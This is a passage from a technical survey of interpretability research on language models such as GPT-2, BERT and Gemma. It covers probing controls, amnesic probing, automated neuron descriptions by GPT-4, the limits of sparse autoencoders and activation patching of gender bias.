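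Researchers have nonetheless kept using control tasks. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied them to 25 models, including three sizes of GPT-2. Averaged over groups of models, linear probes recovered the grammatical form of English words, such as past tense or plural, with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 in nearly every layer and a selectivity of about 0.4 to 0.6. Probes for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", had a selectivity near zero. This is almost inevitable, because a probe that memorises words can learn to match "walked" with "walk" about as easily as with a random label, so the result is little evidence of whether the models group the two words together.

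The best control for a probe depends on what else the probe could use to predict the labels. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could predict the labels from position alone. To account for this, the control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did better than their controls.

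### Removing the information

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is available. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses that information by removing it. They train a linear probe, delete the directions it relied on from the activations, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common label. Then they run the model's word prediction on the reduced activations. If the predictions are worse than after deleting the same number of random directions, the model was probably using something in the directions they removed.

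They tested BERT, the model that fills in blanks, on the activations from which it makes its final prediction. These consist of 768 numbers per word. The table shows results for hidden words, with all accuracies in percent:

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
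| Part of speech | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |

A probe can find the start of a phrase about as reliably as a part of speech, but removing that information lowers BERT's accuracy by less than one point. When BERT's input included the word it had to reproduce, removing phrase starts raised accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. In that setting, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation across six properties between a probe's accuracy and how much the removal reduced BERT's. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

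The large effect for parts of speech is strong evidence that BERT uses this information, but weak evidence that the information forms a separate component. The procedure had to delete 240 of 768 dimensions to hide parts of speech from linear probes, and it probably damaged other information too. Harding's control would check that every other property could still be decoded. Elazar and colleagues instead supplied the true part of speech and retrained the output layer, and accuracy rose to 66.5%, higher than before the removal. This suggests that the model had mainly lost part-of-speech information, although the new layer also benefited from extra training and from labels that BERT never had.

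Li and colleagues tried something similar on GPT-2 Small. For each property, they found the 96 of its 144 attention heads that mattered most for predicting the property, then removed them and measured the loss on ordinary text. Removing the heads for types of name raised the loss from 3.42 to 7.64, and removing those for event roles raised it to 7.04. But removing 96 random heads raised it to 6.94, equivalent to going from about 30 equally likely next tokens to about 1,000. The properties therefore differ only in how much further removing their heads damages a network that has mostly stopped working. As with BERT, the ranking by importance didn't match the ranking by probe accuracy. Parts of speech were the easiest to decode but came third in importance.

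It also matters where the effect of an intervention is measured. Li and Subramani changed words' activations along the difference between two grammatical forms, such as "-ed" and "-ing", and report that the forms are highly steerable. But they measured success with their own probe, so the result shows that the activations crossed the probe's boundary, not that the models wrote different words. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) used probes for the structure of unfinished sentences to change the activations of models that predict the next word, and this did steer the models' behaviour.

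### GPT-4's descriptions of neurons

A probe usually combines hundreds of numbers, so it can succeed without any single neuron representing the concept. Kearney compared individual directions from several parts of GPT-2 Medium on properties such as "plural noun" and "past tense verb", and concluded that neurons represented these properties best. This fits the theoretical expectation that neurons match concepts better than coordinates of the residual stream do.

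Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the labelling. The team, at OpenAI, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure:

1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
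2. For each neuron, show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, token by token with the numbers, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some other excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two:

score = cov(*s*, *a*) / (σ*ₛ* σ*ₐ*)

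where *s* stands for the predicted (or "simulated") activations, *a* for the actual ones, cov for their covariance and σ for a standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it.

Suppose a neuron responds only to "Monday", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to days of the week. In an eight-token text that contains "Monday" and "Tuesday" once each, GPT-4 predicts activity on both, and the score is 0.65. If the text contains "Monday" and no other day, the score is 1, even though the description is just as wrong.

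Most of the real scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average of 0.15 and reports that scores fall in deeper layers. Lee and colleagues got an average of about 0.12 for randomly chosen neurons, using a different model to make the predictions. OpenAI's announcement of the study reports over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, and says that most of these are not very interesting. A later, more exact count found 1,700, which is only 0.6% of all the neurons. The 1,000 best-described neurons were mostly in the early layers.

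A neuron may score low because GPT-4 described it badly or because it has no short description, and both probably happen. GPT-4's descriptions scored worse than people's, but people's scored poorly too. OpenAI suggests that some neurons represent many unrelated concepts, as expected under superposition, and that others may represent single concepts that people have no word for. The low average shows that few of GPT-2's neurons match a concept that GPT-4 could name from five examples. It doesn't show that GPT-2's concepts are alien to people, because the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

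### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description, and the team put them into sentences and checked whether the neuron fired, meaning its activation was above zero. They also searched a large body of text for strings that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the strings fit the description.

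Neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, but only 50% of the strings that made them fire fit the descriptions. One neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence that mentions no day.

The 50% depends partly on choices in the test. It would have been different if the researchers had used more sentences of one type than the other. The cut-off at zero also treats a very weak activation the same as a strong one, so "days of the week" may still be a useful label for a neuron that responds strongly to days and faintly to a few other things. But the low cut-off makes it harder to explain why a neuron didn't fire on words that fit its description, since even a faint response to "Thursday" would have counted as a match.

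The descriptions could score so well and still fail because of the way the score samples text. GPT-4 made its predictions on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if "2001" happens to be in one of the random excerpts. If a fraction *q* of all excerpts contains it, the chance is

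1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ ≈ 5*q*

For *q* = 0.1%, that is about 0.5%. Descriptions that are too broad are therefore not penalized, which is the same weakness as in the "Monday" example.

The wording of the descriptions can also be vague. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", and it is unclear whether this includes pasta or cheese. Another neuron supposedly responds to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", but it is unclear whether it also responds to question marks. A person could explain what they meant, but there is nobody to ask about these descriptions. Vague descriptions also make it easy to overestimate how well a neuron matches a human concept, because readers fill in the concept from their own understanding.

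The team then tested whether neurons whose descriptions mention a concept affect behaviour that depends on it. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If a set of neurons encodes the year, saving their activations from this text and inserting them while the model processes "The year after 2023 is" should make it answer "2001" again. The tests covered numbers, verbs, expressions of time and places, with tasks such as converting miles into kilometres or naming a country's capital. Within a layer, the team swapped a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose descriptions mentioned the concept and had the highest scores.

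On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random; only those chosen for numbers did better. Neurons chosen for having high activations on the relevant words and low activations on others had much larger effects than either group. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure, or 1,280 neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The neurons do contain information about the concepts, but it is spread over large sets that the written descriptions fail to identify. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the behaviour.

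This test is demanding because the descriptions were never meant to cover a neuron's effects. OpenAI had pointed out that they relate a neuron only to the text before it. A neuron that responds to full stops might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or might help to count sentences. A neuron can also track a concept accurately and contribute a little to many tasks without controlling any of them. Its label would then be correct, but the concept could not be isolated in that neuron.

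Some neurons in GPT-2 models have a fairly exact role. *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* (2024) describes one that is active approximately if and only if the previous token contains a comma, and another that responds to medical texts. Both are among the 1–5% of neurons that recur when researchers retrain the model from a different random start.

### When the top examples mislead

Labelling a neuron from the texts that activate it most strongly has a further risk, for people as much as for GPT-4, because the label can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT suggested, in one dataset, that it responded to song titles. When they ran 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia through the same model, the sentences that activated the neuron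 most had nothing to do with song titles. Each dataset alone would have supported a clear label, but the two labels would have contradicted each other.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the fact that ordinary collections of text cover only a narrow range of possible sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for song titles, 4 for chemical formulas and 1 for most other things. Its top examples would all be song titles in a collection of music reviews and formulas in a chemistry textbook. Neither "song titles" nor "chemical formulas" would be a correct label, and adding more music reviews would only make the first look better supported. People made a similar mistake within a single set of pictures when they took the GAN's ceiling unit for a sofa unit.

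Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. The OpenAI study used text from GPT-2's training data both to generate its descriptions and to score them, so a high score doesn't rule out the illusion. OpenAI warns that even high-scoring descriptions could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Automatic description since 2023

Lee and colleagues tried to improve the descriptions by changing the prompt, replacing the long list of tokens and numbers with plain text followed by the most strongly activating words. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, this raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the score went from 0.121 to 0.124, which was not a significant change. The new prompt brought GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4's level, but the typical neuron remained hard to describe.

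EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, has also changed how descriptions are scored. It argues that predicting activations token by token favours broad descriptions. For example, if a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" would cover every active case but still be wrong most of the time. The group instead gives a model the description and asks it to judge whether a whole excerpt would activate the feature ("detection"), or whether the words highlighted in an excerpt are the ones that activate it ("fuzzing"). Both methods take less compute, and including excerpts that don't activate the feature exposes descriptions that are too broad.

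Cost became important as researchers extended the method from neurons to the latents of sparse autoencoders. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that one public collection of these autoencoders, for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, would need tens of millions of descriptions.

Descriptions of GPT-2's neurons come from several sources and don't always agree. As of 2026, Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting the insides of models, lists three for neuron 1774 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "numbers and their related units." One user wrote that the neuron responds to two-digit numbers, often percentages, and another that it responds to words and especially numbers associated with a percentage, particularly in brackets. None of the three has a score. Visitors can have a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write a fourth. The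 GPT-4 Turbo description comes from Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* method, which adds support for newer models and longer texts to OpenAI's original procedure and keeps the default prompts. A stronger model may describe the pattern in the examples more precisely, but it can't correct for examples drawn from too narrow a range of text.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) starts from GPT-2 Small's weights instead of the texts that activate each neuron most. Some first-layer attention heads spread their attention widely, and the share each token gets depends mostly on how far back it is and only weakly on what it is. The combined output of these heads is therefore close to a weighted sum over the surrounding words, so one can estimate how each word raises or lowers a given neuron's activation. This revealed first-layer neurons that respond to the wider context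 and not just to the current word. The method still needs a sample text to estimate how the heads divide their attention, and the approximation holds only for heads with this stable attention pattern.

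## Sparse autoencoders on GPT-2

Most single neurons in GPT-2 are hard to describe, as would be expected if the model stores its features in overlapping directions. Each feature could still have its own distinct direction. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Kong and colleagues used on image generators, are trained to find such directions without labels. Each entry in an SAE's dictionary, called a latent, has a direction and an activation.

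Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. If it did, they could check which latents match human concepts without deciding in advance which concepts to look for.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Let *x* be GPT-2's residual stream at one token. The encoder computes an activation for every latent:

*f* = σ(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc)

The decoder then rebuilds the stream from these activations:

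*x̂* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

Each column of *W*dec is the direction of one latent. The function σ sets most activations to zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the loss

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*f*)

where the first part is the reconstruction error, *S* is a penalty for using many latents or using them strongly, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

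- A ReLU SAE replaces negative values with zero and penalises the sum of the activations.
- A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest activations for each token, so it needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.
- A JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero if it is below a threshold, which it learns separately for each latent.

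Shrinking a ReLU SAE's activations and lengthening its directions to match would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, so training usually fixes each direction's length at 1.

This example uses invented numbers to show how an SAE processes the token "short". The stream has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three latents. Each latent's encoder weights equal its direction, and the biases are zero.

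| Latent | Direction | Weighted sum | Activation | Adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | (3, 0) |
| "short" | (0, 1) | 4 | 4 | (0, 4) |
| "number" | (−0.8, −0.6) | −4.8 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (3, 4), so the reconstruction is exact, and the penalty is (3 + 4)*λ* = 7*λ*. Real SAEs have thousands of latents, often with dozens active on a token, and reconstruct the stream only approximately.

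### Dictionaries for GPT-2 Small

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using 300 million tokens of web text. Five of them are in the table:

| Latents in the dictionary | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
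| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last column shows how well GPT-2 predicts text when the rebuilt stream replaces the original. A score of 100% means it predicts as well as with the original, and 0% means it predicts as badly as with the stream set to zero.

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest and 58% less error, but the gains shrink as the dictionaries grow. Doubling from 768 to 1,536 latents cut the error by 18%, while the last doubling cut it by only 6%.

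A score of 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because setting the stream to zero makes the model almost useless. If that raised the loss by 7, a score of 98% would still mean a rise of 0.14.

Another common score, the share of variance explained, makes SAEs look even better. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models and found that those for GPT-2 explained 99.6% of the variance. But a few tokens in GPT-2 have enormous values in a few coordinates, so 97% of the variance lies along a single direction. The SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly but left about 14% of the remaining variance unexplained. Because the remaining variance is only 3% of the total, this error lowers the score by only about 0.4 percentage points.

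Even a low error wouldn't show that the latents match concepts, so Leask and colleagues tried to classify texts using a single latent, for example by language or by whether an Amazon review was positive. Across eight datasets, accuracy did not consistently improve with dictionary size.

### Splitting and recombining

If an SAE's latents were GPT-2's own concepts, a larger dictionary should add the missing ones and leave the rest unchanged. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A drop in the smaller SAE's error means the added latent carries new information, while a rise means the SAE now represents the same thing twice. For the GPT-2 SAEs, the result depended mostly on the cosine similarity between the new latent's direction and the closest direction in the smaller dictionary. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error,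 and the others tended to increase it.

By that standard, 657 of the latents in the dictionary of 1,536 were missing from the dictionary of 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 22% higher on tokens where this latent is active than on other tokens, compared with 13% higher for the larger SAE.

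The other latents also changed, and some split into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite an example from an earlier study, in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, became three latents in a larger SAE, including one for letters and one for digits. Such splitting is like learning the word "oak" after "tree" and does little harm by itself.

Other latents in the larger dictionaries seemed to combine several from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain why with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every combination, but it uses two active latents for a blue square. Only one is active if the dictionary instead has a latent for each of the nine combinations. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, although "blue square"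 adds no information to "blue" and "square".

To split such latents into parts, the team trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It had to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of only 2,304, using four on average. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It split a latent for rugby into parts for sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R.

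GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions of the latents and their pieces. As a check, the team gave it the descriptions of a latent's pieces and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the latents of an SAE with 3,072 entries trained directly on GPT-2. Replacing the pieces with those latents and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

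These results are evidence against the idea of one true list of features, but I don't think they count much against human-likeness. Human concepts can have parts too, since people who know of Einstein also know that he was a famous German-born scientist. The initial E is a stranger part, though it is useful for predicting spelling, which the model has to do. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another.

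Leask and colleagues found the same mixture of new and overlapping latents in two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and leave open whether a network has a single correct set of features.

### Absorption

Human concepts form hierarchies, in which every oak is a tree and every tree is a plant. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that SAEs handle hierarchies badly. They used SAEs published by Google DeepMind to study the first letters of words in Gemma 2 2B, where the correct answer is always known.

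One SAE has a latent, number 6510, that looks like a detector of words that start with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe finds for "starts with S", about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

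Removing latent 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent. When the team first took the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so this narrow latent had absorbed part of the general concept of starting with S.

The invented example above shows why training favors this. If the "short" latent changes its direction from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8), it can reconstruct (3, 4) by itself with an activation of 5, and the penalty falls from 7 to 5. The "starts with S" latent must then be zero on "short" but still active on other S words, such as "sun" at (3, 0). Encoder weights of (1, −0.75) achieve this, giving 0 for "short" and 3 for "sun". The reconstruction is still perfect and the loss is lower, but the "starts with S" latent now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

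Chanin and colleagues prove such a result and demonstrate it on artificial data with four features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. Their measure counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over, so it probably underestimates absorption. They did not test GPT-2, but the SAE's objective causes absorption, so SAEs for GPT-2 are probably affected too.

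A "tree" latent that is inactive for oaks would not be human-like, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it most strongly would not notice that oaks are missing. Gemma's "starts with L" concept was also split into one latent for capitals and one for small letters. A researcher can find and combine those two latents, but the exceptions to an absorbed concept may be scattered over many latents for individual words.

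The fault seems to lie with the SAE, not with Gemma. A linear probe identified first letters better than the best latent of any SAE in the study, so the model has a usable direction for "starts with S". The SAE lacks a latent for that direction that is active whenever it should be.

### Different seeds

An SAE's results depend on its random seed, as did those of the models Locatello and colleagues trained. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of latents recurred between SAEs trained with different random seeds on the same activations from Llama 3 8B.

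Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents recurred less often across runs than latents picked at random. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one, and counted a latent as recurring if another run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, and four other models gave similar results. Of 50 latents picked at random from each of the five models, 19 to 27 had no match.

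They trace this to the direction that holds 97% of GPT-2's variance. Suppose that direction is (1, 0). A single latent can represent it, but so can two latents that contribute (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), because their sideways parts cancel. Training a TopK SAE doesn't penalize strong activations, so it doesn't favor the single latent, and each seed produces a different combination. Removing one of the pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. In GPT-2 and three other models, removing only the sideways parts caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latents. An ablation can therefore make a latent look important when the damage comes from a broken cancellation rather than the loss of a concept.

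Adding a penalty on activation strength mostly solved this problem. In GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the error outside the main direction changed by less than 1%. Removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards also worked. But with or without this second fix, only 44–68% of all latents recurred, depending on the model.

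Leask and colleagues also trained GPT-2 SAEs with a sparsity penalty, and theirs were much more consistent. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match at the same cut-off of 0.7. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since Leask and colleagues trained on 300 million tokens and Delisle and Tan on 5 million.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with less data to one trained with 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of latents closely matched a latent in the larger run, and with 50 million, 29% did. The reconstructions were already close to those of the larger run at 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that more data would leave the latents mostly unchanged.

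According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that change from run to run carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that do recur. If so, the activations determine the subspace but not the axes within it, just as a rotation can replace size and colour with two mixtures of them. A researcher could then use the subspace to study whether GPT-2 represents a topic, but could not get a list of GPT-2's separate concepts from one SAE.

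### The circle of weekdays

An SAE represents each activation as a sum of directions, but some concepts need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues describe a GPT-2 example that Engels and colleagues reported in 2024. The activations for weekday names form a circle when they are rebuilt from one cluster of SAE latents.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 1. Along the direction that points to Monday, they have these values:

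| Day | Value |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same position along this direction. Adding a second direction at right angles gives each day its own position, and moving forward one day is a rotation of about 51 degrees.

An SAE could also give each day its own latent. Only one latent would then need to be active per day, and each would have a simple, correct description. But the order of the week would lie in the angles between the latents, so reading the descriptions one at a time would not reveal it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that SAEs can capture curved shapes either with a group of latents that spans the whole shape or with latents that each cover a small part of it.

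The circle is some of the better evidence that GPT-2 has human-like concepts, because it reproduces how people relate the days to each other, not just which words are days. But its shape alone doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the circle, for example to work out which day comes after Sunday.

### Planted features and random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to say how many an SAE finds. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each data point. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

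When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A feature counted as recovered if a latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

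This test was harder than the one with four features because the directions overlapped heavily. But the features were independent, unlike those of a real network. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations between features would only make the task harder, which seems likely given how hierarchies affect SAEs.

Their second experiment used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that kept part of the network at or near its random starting values. One froze the directions and another froze the encoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the directions move during training but required them to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

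The soft-frozen version did almost as well as a fully trained SAE. In one comparison on Gemma, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAE. Another test measured how easy the latents were to describe. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 200 latents, and a second copy used it to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent, when half of them did. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. The two were also about equally good for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people speak in Paris.

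The soft-frozen directions are less random than the name suggests, however, because they could still change considerably during training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen latents' encoder was also free to learn.

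Completely random directions did clearly worse on two of the measures. They explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 for editing, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE. But they matched the trained SAE at classifying texts with a single latent. Both had an accuracy of 0.70, and guessing would give 0.50. The SAEs for Gemma had 73,728 latents, and in a collection that large some will track a given concept by chance. Finding one latent that predicts positive reviews is therefore poor evidence that the SAE has found a concept the model learned.

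Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgement on the method itself. In a complementary baseline, researchers randomise the language model instead of the SAE. Heap and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SAEs can be used to interpret randomly initialised transformers too. As with probes on a random GPT-2, such a result can only reflect patterns in the text.

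### Effects that depend on the context

A latent with a clear description might still be of little use for changing one concept at a time. Hoang and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents. They removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. The changes rarely pointed in roughly the same direction each time, as they should if the latent worked like a single control.

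The team compared latents involved in recalling facts, such as the country a city is in, with latents involved in operations on the prompt itself, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. The effects of the fact-recall latents more often had some structure, though it was usually spread over several directions. The effects of the prompt-operation latents were mostly scattered, as one would expect if they help with copying, because the word to be copied differs from prompt to prompt. A latent of this kind may do one definite job without representing a concept like "tree" or "door".

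To find the latents that control a city's country, the team searched for the smallest set sufficient to change the answer. Over 5,000 examples, the search selected 12,900 latents in one SAE and 2,828 and 3,654 in the other two. One latent was very unlikely to be enough, since the examples cover many cities and countries, but these sets are still much larger than one component per concept.

### Attempts to repair the method

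In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) try to make SAEs more stable. Each latent has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and decoder weights, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. In ordinary SAEs, these two sets of weights are nearly unrelated for many latents. Brzozowski and Chung force the inner product of the two to equal 1 for every latent. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this improved the reconstructions, made the latents more similar across seeds and almost eliminated latents that never become active. Such latents had made up about 20% of a standard ReLU SAE with 4,096 latents.

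Stability doesn't guarantee that the latents are right. In the example with "short", the latents satisfy this condition both before and after absorption. The inner product for "starts with S" is (1, −0.75)·(1, 0) = 1. The new "short" latent needs encoder weights of (0, 1.25) to reach an activation of 5, and (0, 1.25)·(0.6, 0.8) is also 1. Two runs could therefore learn the same latent, with the same words left out.

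In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use labels to assign concepts to latents, instead of discovering concepts without labels. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people and asked it questions about six kinds of fact, such as a person's birth date or university. Their SAE has 10,000 ordinary latents and six reserved ones, one for each kind of fact. After the usual SAE training, a second stage uses the labels to make the right reserved latent active for each question, and penalises correlations between the reserved latents and the others.

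The main test swapped one concept for another by changing the reserved latents, which should make the model answer with a different kind of fact. The swap succeeded 94.8% of the time. Another test measured how concentrated each concept was in a single latent, and an ordinary SAE scored 0.000 for all six concepts.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match comes from the supervised training and need not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. They also tested a copy of GPT-2 that had been trained on the same six kinds of fact, which may have made them easier to separate than in the original model.

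## Interventions on GPT-2's activations

Deleting directions from a network, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, can cause damage that has nothing to do with the concept in question. Researchers studying GPT-2 therefore often replace an activation with one that the model itself computed for a different text. This is activation patching, and it resembles the swaps that Besserve and colleagues made between generated faces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

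1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one part, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but give that part the saved activation.
3. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run on the second text.

If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the part probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. The rest of the model still receives the Colosseum text, so any change in the answer must come from the copied activation. If the two texts differ in only one respect, the change is also some evidence of what the part represents.

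### Gender bias

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used patching to find the parts of GPT-2 that link professions to gender. They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

| Text | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
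| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

Changing "nurse" to "man" multiplies the ratio by about 94. The total effect is this factor minus 1, or about 93. Across 2,873 texts made from 17 templates and 169 professions, the total effect averaged 112 in GPT-2 Small but 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the association comes from training.

To measure how much of the effect passes through one part of the model, the team left "nurse" in the text and gave that part the activation it has for "man". They call the resulting change the indirect effect. Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in the residual stream at the profession word, including the word's initial code. Replacing the most influential 4% of these numbers had as much effect as replacing all of them.

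This apparent compact representation of gender may instead represent the word "nurse", because 57% of the selected numbers came from the initial code and the first layer. Replacing many of those comes close to replacing the word itself, which would also remove hospitals and patients from the context. The measure covers only the two pronouns, so it can't distinguish a change of gender from a change of word.

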